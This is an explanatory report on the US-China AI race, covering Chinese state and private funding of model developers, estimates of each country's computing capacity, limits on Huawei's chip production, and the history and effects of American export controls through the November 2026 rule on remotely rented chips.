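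After a 75% price cut, a developer needs four times as much use to earn the same revenue, and the extra use takes computing power. Efficient models reduce the cost of each answer, so a low price isn't necessarily below cost. The two listed companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were still losing money when they went public. Z.ai had revenue of about 310 million yuan in 2024 and lost nearly 3 billion yuan. MiniMax reported revenue of $53 million and a loss of $512 million for the first nine months of 2025, although more than half of that loss was an accounting adjustment to the value of investors' shares.

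Chinese developers still depend on investors for most of what they spend, although low prices attract users and Moonshot's sales suggest that a developer with a strong model can earn revenue from them. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reported that some of DeepSeek's backers have pressed it to find more ways to charge users, while Liang has told investors that he puts research ahead of short-term profit.

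### How Chinese state money reaches AI companies

Foreign venture capital firms financed much of the first generation of Chinese internet companies, including Alibaba. Government money has since played a larger role, as ChinaTalk describes in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. In *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026) found that the number of investments by government venture funds has risen rapidly since 2014, and that their growth gradually overtook that of private funds. They attribute the shift to a reform of China's Budget Law.

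The main instrument is the government guidance fund. A ministry, province or city puts in some of the capital and invites state-owned companies, banks and private investors to add more. The fund's managers then buy stakes in companies to both earn a return and advance the government's priorities. Unlike a subsidy, a stake lets the government get its money back, with a profit, if the company does well.

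Stanford HAI estimates that these funds invested $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies. Its count of private investment excludes this money. Spread evenly over 24 years, the $184 billion comes to $7.7 billion a year. Adding that to China's $12.4 billion of private investment in 2025 reduces the American advantage from 23 times to 14. If the funds had invested the whole $184 billion in the last 10 of those years, the average would be $18.4 billion a year and the advantage about nine times.

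These sources don't include a figure for 2025, when the funds may have invested faster. But to reach the American total, they would have had to put $273 billion into AI companies that year, about one and a half times what they invested in the previous 24 years combined.

Disclosed investment also leaves out other Chinese money. When Alibaba builds a data centre or a founder pays his own company's bills, there may be no financing round to count. Subsidies don't appear either. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan ($84 million) of vouchers in July 2025 to help companies pay for rented computing power. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several provinces with cheap electricity had cut power bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips. This support matters to small companies, but the Shanghai programme is tiny compared with DeepSeek's latest round.

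In March 2025 Beijing also announced a state venture fund of $138 billion for AI and other advanced technologies. Over its planned 20 years, the fund would average only about $7 billion a year for all those technologies. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, set up in early 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), concentrates on AI. It invested 1 billion yuan in each of DeepSeek's two rounds, a little over 1% of the total.

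Officials direct this support according to national plans. In its 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Local governments responded with their own funds, research parks and subsidies. The State Council's AI Plus initiative, from August 2025, promotes the use of AI, and aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It could help model developers by bringing them paying customers, although the price war limits the revenue from each one.

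### What economists have found about state venture funding

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tests whether government funds waste money on weak companies. It compares the Chinese AI companies that government venture funds chose with those that private funds chose, by location, performance before the investment, and growth afterwards. One of its measures of performance is how much software a company had produced.

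The government funds invested in more of the country and picked companies with weaker records, but those companies then grew faster than the privately backed ones. This is weaker evidence of the funds' skill than it sounds, because high percentage growth is easier from a low base. A company that goes from two software products to six has grown by 200%, while one that goes from 20 to 40 has grown by 100% but added five times as many products.

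The study also found that private investors tend to follow the government. Among AI companies that received both kinds of money, 71% got the government's first, according to *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary from Stanford's centre on China's economy (SCCEI). Government funds may have found the same good companies sooner, but private money followed most strongly when a company with a weak record had received an investment from its hometown government. This suggests that private investors treated the government's investment as information about the company, since local officials may know things that its results don't yet show.

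If so, the state's effect on AI funding is larger than the sums it invests. Stanford SCCEI says it is still unclear whether the resulting innovation justifies the cost. The findings cover AI companies of every kind, most of which do not develop frontier models. A fund that spreads modest investments across the country can help many small companies survive, but a single frontier developer needs billions of dollars.

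### Whether the state paid for the leading Chinese models

DeepSeek is the clearest example of a Chinese company that built its best-known models without state investors. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, his hedge fund, which trades shares using mathematical models. DeepSeek took no outside investment until June 2026, after it had released V3, R1 and V4.

At one point the plan was for the national AI fund to lead the first round, according to Mint, but it ended up investing about $150 million. State investors together supplied 2% of the money. Liang put in about $3 billion himself and had nearly all the other investors go through a partnership he controls, which gives them no votes and bars them from selling for five years. The exception was the national fund, which invested directly and kept its voting rights.

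The state's share was much larger in DeepSeek's second round, four months later. State investors provided 27% of the money, or about 28 billion yuan ($4.3 billion), and five of them, including China Mobile and China Life, put in between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan each, according to Zhidongxi. Tencent and the battery maker CATL were still the biggest backers. State money had little to do with DeepSeek's past models, but it will fund a substantial part of the next ones.

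Z.ai has a closer connection to the state. Researchers from Tsinghua University, a public university in Beijing, founded it in 2019 to commercialise their laboratory's work. In March 2025 the company raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors backed by the city of Hangzhou, then 500 million from a state-owned company in Zhuhai and 300 million from a state fund in Chengdu. This total of about 1.8 billion yuan would cover roughly seven months of losses at the 2024 rate. Z.ai also had private backers, including Alibaba and Tencent, which might have invested more if the cities had not. Still, state money paid for a significant part of its work in the period before its recent GLM models.

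The other leading developers are funded more like DeepSeek. Alibaba and ByteDance pay for Qwen and Doubao from their own businesses. Meituan's venture arm led Moonshot's May round, in which the state-owned China Mobile was one of several smaller investors. All of these companies may have benefited from cheap electricity, tax breaks or subsidised computing, and they certainly hired graduates of public universities. That support is hard to measure, but direct investment is easier to trace, and it suggests that private money has been the main source of funding for most of the leading Chinese models so far.

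### American government support

The US government also supports AI, though its direct spending is small. According to Stanford HAI, it committed about $20.4 billion to AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, less than a third of what Anthropic raised in one round. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave four frontier developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) agreements worth up to $200 million each. For companies with revenue in the tens of billions, the money matters less than having the government as a customer.

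Research grants paid for some of the ideas behind current models long before companies could make money from them. For example, the US Air Force funded early work on reinforcement learning by Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton at the University of Massachusetts. Investment totals that start in 2013 leave out these early grants, just as totals for Chinese investment leave out the public money that built up Tsinghua's laboratories.

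The government can also help without spending anything. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for large data centres and open federal land to them. Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres by 2029, was presented at the White House, but the money comes from OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an investment company backed by the Abu Dhabi government. State capital, some of it foreign, is therefore also helping to build American computing power.

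Tax relief is probably worth more to the large companies than the contracts. A law from July 2025 lets a business deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year it starts using it, instead of over several years. A profitable company that installs $10 billion of chips can lower its tax bill that year by up to $2.1 billion, at the federal rate of 21%. It pays most of that back later through smaller deductions, so the benefit resembles an interest-free loan. This helps companies that have started borrowing to build.

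## Computing power in each country

Much of this spending goes on chips, and American companies have far more of them than Chinese companies do. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. All of China had access to about 2.8 million, including chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. The gap is growing because Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing capacity in 2026 as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

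### How chips become a model

The training compute of a run depends on four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × training time

The share achieved is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and some fail.

LongCat 2.0, a model that Meituan described in June 2026, makes a good example. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for every token, which is a short fragment of text. LongCat activates about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters at a time and learned from about 35 trillion tokens:

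6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meituan says it trained the model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, infers from the company's remarks about memory that they were similar to Huawei's Ascend 910B. That chip has about a third of an H100's peak speed, or 330 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Cunningham assumes that the chips reached 30% of this speed while they were working. If failures and restarts also cost 30% of the time, the cluster averaged 21% of its peak:

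50,000 × 3.3 × 10¹⁴ × 0.21 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

At that rate the run would take about 33 days, but Meituan hasn't published the actual duration. Cunningham considers losses of 25% to 60% of the time, which would mean a run of one to two months.

### The training compute of leading models

The same rule gives a rough figure for Kimi K3, which activates 104 billion parameters. Moonshot hasn't said how much data it used, so Cunningham assumes the same 35 trillion tokens as LongCat and gets about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Moonshot used twice as much data, the true figure would be twice as high.

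The leading American developers generally don't publish their training compute either. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has put the American advantage in training compute at roughly 16 times, according to Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*. This is a second-hand figure, but American laboratories clearly have enough chips for it. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips could in theory complete a run the size of Kimi K3's in five days. In 90 days they could do 18 times as much:

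18 × 2.4 × 10²⁵ ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If each GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, those chips would be only about 7% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

### How much each country has

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity the five American laboratories use, mainly from the electrical power they disclose, financial filings and Epoch's own study of large data centres. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up China's chips from every known source.

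| User | Millions of H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |
| All of China | 2.8 | 1.8–4.8 |

OpenAI alone had more than half as much computing power as all of China, where many companies share the total. OpenAI's capacity had grown from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025.

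The five laboratories use only part of the computing power that American companies own. The leading chip designers had supplied about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide when ChinaTalk made its count. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the capacity it tracks at the end of 2025, which would be about 14 million H100-equivalents, or five times China's total. The American and Chinese totals overlap because Chinese companies rent some chips from American owners. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* points out that the leading laboratories can grow faster than world chip production for a few years by taking a larger share of existing chips.

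### Where China's computing power comes from

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports, mostly from Nvidia | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

By ChinaTalk's median estimates, about two-thirds of the computing power available to China came from foreign chips. Legal imports are the most certain part, because the sellers publish accounts. They include about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. These equal only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the measure is based on arithmetic speed, and the H20 is slow at arithmetic. But its memory is fast, so it is much more useful for running models for customers than this figure suggests.

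Smuggled chips are harder to count. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after a single new case, in which executives of the server maker Supermicro allegedly plotted to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a higher median of 660,000 smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The largest and least certain part of China's supply is capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, much of it in Southeast Asia. They can probably use it for large training runs, since the heavy data traffic in a run is between chips in the same data centre. ChinaTalk doubted this because of the delay in sending data over long distances. The Wall Street Journal reported in November that many Chinese laboratories had trained models in places such as Malaysia and Indonesia, in an article that the Hindustan Times reprinted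 as *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. VOA quotes the consultant Paul Triolo saying that Moonshot and Alibaba rely on such data centres more than other developers do. The American rule of 19 November puts this part of the supply at risk.

Two checks support the overall total. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the work that Chinese AI systems perform, also came to 2.8 million, although its author warns that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. A reader's comment under the first article cites a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that puts the country's computing power at 1.59 × 10²¹ operations a second at the end of 2025. If those are 16-bit operations, that is equivalent to 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

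### What limits Chinese chip production

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million AI chips. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or up to 6% at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals.

Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits onto a silicon wafer, out of China. Epoch AI thinks Chinese replacements are unlikely before 2030. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, prints fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times on older machines, which is slower and costs more. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fits 224 million for Nvidia's Rubin.

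SMIC also has a lower yield, which is the share of finished dies (the individual pieces of silicon) that work. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, and a simple model of this is:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

In an example from Epoch AI, a 137 mm² phone processor has a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, an 800 mm² die would have a yield of 12%. The low yield of large dies probably explains why Huawei replaced the two 665 mm² dies in its Ascend 910C with two of about 400 mm² in the newer 950. Under the example's assumptions, that change raises the yield from 18% to 35%, but each die has less room for circuits. SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that it takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

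Even so, SMIC can probably make more dies than Huawei can equip with memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that the Ascend chips it forecasts would need at most 20,000 wafers a month, a third of the advanced capacity it expected SMIC to have in 2026. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarcer. It consists of stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor and supply it with data very quickly. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share this year.

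Epoch's breakdown of the 1.5 million Ascends shows the shortage. Half are 950PRs, which probably use slower memory instead of HBM. Another 430,000 are older 910Cs with foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or that smugglers brought in during 2025. Only 240,000 have Chinese HBM, and the remaining 80,000 depend on newly smuggled supplies.

The figure of 240,000 chips may be too high. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT, the main Chinese supplier, was still testing the type of memory these chips need and was unlikely to mass-produce it within the year. Other Chinese chip designers compete for the same wafers and memory. Cambricon, for example, aimed to make 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

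Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In an optimistic case for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be a large increase, but the total would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

Huawei does better with the links between chips, which matter because the thousands of chips in a training run constantly exchange results. Nvidia's fastest network joins 72 chips, and Huawei's CloudMatrix joins 384. A new Huawei system, due in late 2026, will join 8,192. Every chip in Nvidia's network can communicate with every other at full speed, but Huawei can't provide that for 8,192 chips, so distant chips must share parts of the network that may be congested. The system could still work well if its software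 keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips.

That software, called CANN, is far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep choosing Western chips for training whenever they can get them. Each large run on Chinese chips should help Huawei find and fix faults, so this weakness may shrink sooner than the memory shortage.

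### Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Nvidia's Rubin

The 950DT is the version of Huawei's newest chip that has high-bandwidth memory and is suited to training. In late November, Tom's Hardware still described it as upcoming. The rival chip closest to it in release date is Rubin, which Nvidia began shipping in August.

A chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. FP8 uses eight bits and FP4 uses four, which makes FP4 faster but less precise. One PFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations a second. The computing speeds below come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, and the link speeds come from Epoch AI.

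| | Ascend 950DT | Rubin | Rubin's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in FP8 | 1 PFLOPS | 17.5 PFLOPS | 17.5 times |
| Speed in FP4, training | 2 PFLOPS | 35 PFLOPS | 17.5 times |
| Speed in FP4, serving users | 2 PFLOPS | 50 PFLOPS | 25 times |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB | 2 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 19.2–22 TB/s | About 5 times |
| Link to other chips, one way | 1.0 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8 times |

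Comparing chips' speeds in different number formats is misleading. For example, comparing Rubin's 50 PFLOPS in FP4 with the 950DT's 1 PFLOPS in FP8 makes the gap look twice as large as it is. In FP8, the 950DT is about half as fast as the H100, which came out in 2022. Huawei plans a 2029 chip with 7.2 PFLOPS in FP8, less than half of what Rubin offers now.

These are peak speeds, and the gap in practice depends on the task. Training requires a lot of arithmetic, while serving users often depends more on moving data through memory, where Huawei is less far behind. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300, from the generation before Rubin, does the work of eight to ten 950DTs for training but only about three for serving users.

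### Chinese models trained on Chinese chips

Many Chinese models can run on Ascend chips after being trained on other chips. Claims that a developer also trained its model on Chinese chips are rarer, and the evidence for them varies.

| Model | Reported use of Chinese chips | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra | Training run on about 6,000 Ascends | Huawei's own report |
| Meituan's LongCat 2.0 | Full training run on more than 50,000 chips | Meituan's own report, which Cunningham finds technically consistent |
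| DeepSeek V4 | Part of the training | A Reuters report that doesn't settle which stage |
| DeepSeek V5 | Training under way on Ascends | Unnamed people quoted by The Wall Street Journal |
| Alibaba's next Qwen models | Training under way on Alibaba's own chips | A statement by its chief executive, Eddie Wu |

LongCat is the most important completed case because of the size of its training run. Meituan says the run finished without having to go back to an earlier saved version, but no outsider has verified this, and the company hasn't said which chips it used. LongCat shows that Chinese chips can complete a large run, but it doesn't show that they can produce a leading model, because it performs about as well as Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in independent tests.

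The case for DeepSeek V4 is weaker. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had been allocated roughly 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham calculates that that many chips could serve DeepSeek's users and do much of its post-training, but there is no good evidence that DeepSeek used them for pretraining.

V5 would be a much stronger test if DeepSeek completes it mainly on Ascends, but there is some reason to doubt that it will. In September, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned a cluster of at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs but would at first use it only to serve users, according to Hardwareluxx's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. DeepSeek may be training V5 on other Ascends, or its plans may have changed as foreign chips became harder to get. Wu's statement about Qwen comes from a news aggregator's copy of a press report, Head Topics' *US Chip Curbs Push Chinese AI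 Labs Toward Huawei Ascend Processors*, and it is unclear how much of the training the statement covers.

On paper, China will soon have enough of its own chips to train a model like Kimi K3. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete the pretraining in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. Epoch AI's forecast of 320,000 950DTs for 2026 would be enough for several such clusters. But a run of 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which 50,000 GB300s could do in 90 days, would take the same number of 950DTs about two years and five months. To finish sooner, a developer would need far more chips in one cluster, and today's Chinese clusters are small. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in the country, has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in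 Tennessee, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026).

### Whether cheap electricity makes up for scarce chips

Some people think China can make up for its weaker chips by using more of them, because it has plenty of electricity. Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, made this argument on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2026. He asked why China couldn't "just put 4x, 10x, as many chips together" when energy is free, and added that China makes 60% of the world's mainstream chips.

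China has an advantage in power and construction. In Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, electricity costs about 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with about 0.80 in Beijing. New data centres in Ulanqab take 12 to 18 months to build, while American ones usually take 18 to 24. These figures come from a Financial Times report summarised in Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026). According to the same report, China has 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in operation, compared with 56 in the United States, and Chinese companies are building or have announced about 50 gigawatts more.

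Cheap power can also help China make up for its chips' lower energy efficiency. Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work for the same electricity, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, so a data centre using Chinese chips needs about 2.5 times as much power to match one using Nvidia's.

But Huang's argument fails because China doesn't have the extra chips to plug in. Horinger uses 170 megawatts to run the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, or 2.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need:

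880,000 × 2.1 kilowatts ≈ 1.8 gigawatts

With some extra for cooling, that is about the 2 gigawatts that the Chinese energy company Envision plans for a single new campus in Ulanqab, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). To match Nvidia's output this year, Huawei would have to make about 39 million chips of its current mix instead of 1.5 million. China's large production of mainstream chips doesn't help, because most of those chips go into products like cars and washing machines and can't train a model, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*.

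Electricity could become an advantage for China later. If China gains access to many more chips, it can probably house and power them faster than the United States could. For now, Huawei can't meet demand at home, so its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has ruled out a full expansion abroad.

### Experiments and customers

Cunningham estimates that the final training run may take a fifth or less of the computing power used to develop a model. Researchers use the rest to test designs and data on smaller models and to do post-training. A developer that can run fewer tests is more likely to miss a better design or to find a flaw only during the expensive final run.

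Developers also need chips to serve customers. OpenAI divided its capacity about equally between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Suppose a Chinese developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents does the same. If use of its products grows by half and it can't get more chips, serving everyone takes 75,000 and leaves 25,000 for research, half as much as before. Otherwise it has to turn customers away and lose revenue that could have helped pay for the next model.

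Chinese developers have had to limit the use of their models. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions soon after it released Kimi K3 in July, and limited use again in October after an update. Since mid-November DeepSeek has restricted the length of documents its chatbot will read to free chips for training, people familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal. Engineers working for DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the newspaper that research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because they lacked computing power.

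## What American export controls have done

American export controls are a major reason Chinese developers are short of computing power. Since October 2022, the US government has kept Nvidia's fastest chips off the legal Chinese market. But the rules had enough gaps that about two-thirds of China's computing power still came from foreign chips at the end of 2025. The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, targets the largest gap, the renting of chips abroad.

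### Chips designed to fit the rules

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of links to other chips, and applicants could expect a refusal. The same rule covered chipmaking tools and required "U.S. persons" to get a licence before supporting the production of certain advanced chips in China (BIS 2022).

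Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both limits, so the company slowed the links between chips and sold the modified versions to China as the A800 and H800. For AI work, the H800 did arithmetic as fast as the H100. DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of link speed. It now relied on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For the H100, this gives:

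990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

BIS also limited performance density, or TPP divided by the chip's area, so that a designer couldn't avoid the controls by splitting a fast chip into several small ones. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) describes two tiers, one for the most powerful data-centre chips and one for weaker chips that could still train large AI systems. For a large chip, the lower tier started at a TPP of 2,400. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP was just below that.

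| Nvidia chip | TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | Licence required since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | Free until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | Normally refused until January 2026, then case by case |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | Normally refused |

The 2023 rule also required suppliers to get a licence before shipping an advanced chip to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever that company was located. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the aim was to stop Chinese companies from training their models in data centres in other countries.

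But the restriction applied only to shipping chips. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had long advised that the export rules did not cover a company that only provides computing capacity, because it ships nothing to its customer. ByteDance needed a licence to import H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian owner without one.

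### Memory, tools and an abandoned worldwide rule

In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and additional chipmaking tools, which China needed to make its own AI chips. It also added 140 organisations, most of them in China, to a trade blacklist called the Entity List, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). The new regulation, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), applies a legal principle that extends American controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. This allowed BIS to restrict high-bandwidth memory from South Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's supply.

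The 2024 rule did not affect the memory that Chinese companies had already stockpiled. Huawei is only now running out, so the rule is having much of its effect on chip production two years later.

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration published a much broader plan, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for 18 favoured countries. One worry behind it was data-centre growth in Malaysia, which had added about three gigawatts of capacity in a few years. Patel told ChinaTalk that much of this capacity was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

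The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS instead warned suppliers to treat the training of models for Chinese companies as a "red flag" for possible military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Chinese companies therefore remained largely free to rent computing power remotely for another 18 months. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to restrict remote access, but it has not become law.

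### The reversals over the H20 and H200

American policy on the H20 changed twice in 2025. In April the government began requiring Nvidia to get a licence to sell the chip in China, which stopped sales there. In July it promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales.

By then Beijing was discouraging purchases. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and officials urged companies to avoid the chip. The Financial Times reported that in September the regulator told the largest technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China.

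President Trump said in December 2025 that he would also allow sales of the much faster H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the government. BIS (2026) began to judge applications case by case under a rule that took effect on 15 January. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, which includes the H200 but not Blackwell chips. The exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply and that production for China won't take factory capacity from them. The buyer must have adequate security, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

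However, BIS continued to apply a presumption of denial to licences for Chinese companies' sites in most other countries, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore.

China again resisted. Reuters reported in January that Chinese customs officials had told agents the H200 was not permitted. Chinese companies want these chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, quotes an executive of a large Chinese cloud company who called the impact of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". The government has to weigh that against its wish for a domestic chip industry, because buying from Nvidia takes orders away from Huawei and Washington could cut off supply again. An American decision to sell more chips therefore adds to China's computing power only if Beijing lets companies buy them.

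China also retaliated after the December 2024 rules by announcing a ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and other products. The ban puts pressure on American industry but does not give Chinese developers any more chips.

### The new rule on rented computing power

BIS (2026) said the November rule was meant to keep companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. It also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over it.

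A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the centre will give companies based in China access to more than 12 million TPP. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to one data centre or to several that work together as a unit. In H100s, it comes to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

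Press reports round this to 750, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) does. It is very little for a frontier developer. If 750 H100s ran at 30% of their peak speed, a training run the size of Cunningham's estimate for Kimi K3 would take:

2.4 × 10²⁵ ÷ (750 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 3.4 years

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that the rule is a licence requirement, not a ban. VOA reported that, in guidance on 1 December, BIS said some operators already serving Chinese customers must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. BIS will review their requests case by case, so the effect depends on how many it approves.

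Under the regulation, operators that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions". BIS's legal authority to require these licences may be uncertain. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition the licences would lift, and that BIS had urged Congress to pass a law on remote access. But an operator that wants to keep buying Nvidia chips has a strong reason to comply.

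Suppliers must also learn more about their customers' customers. If a data centre won't provide enough information about whom it serves, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. Chips already abroad may also need a new licence if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

An exception covers systems that only recommend products or content, provided the exporter reports the arrangement. The exception could help ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations, but it doesn't cover systems that generate new content.

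Another part of the rule requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Shipments to about 40 countries already needed such licences, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Shipments to recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the suppliers file monthly reports. The exemption doesn't cover renting out the chips, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence to rent more than the threshold to Chinese customers.

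BIS may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

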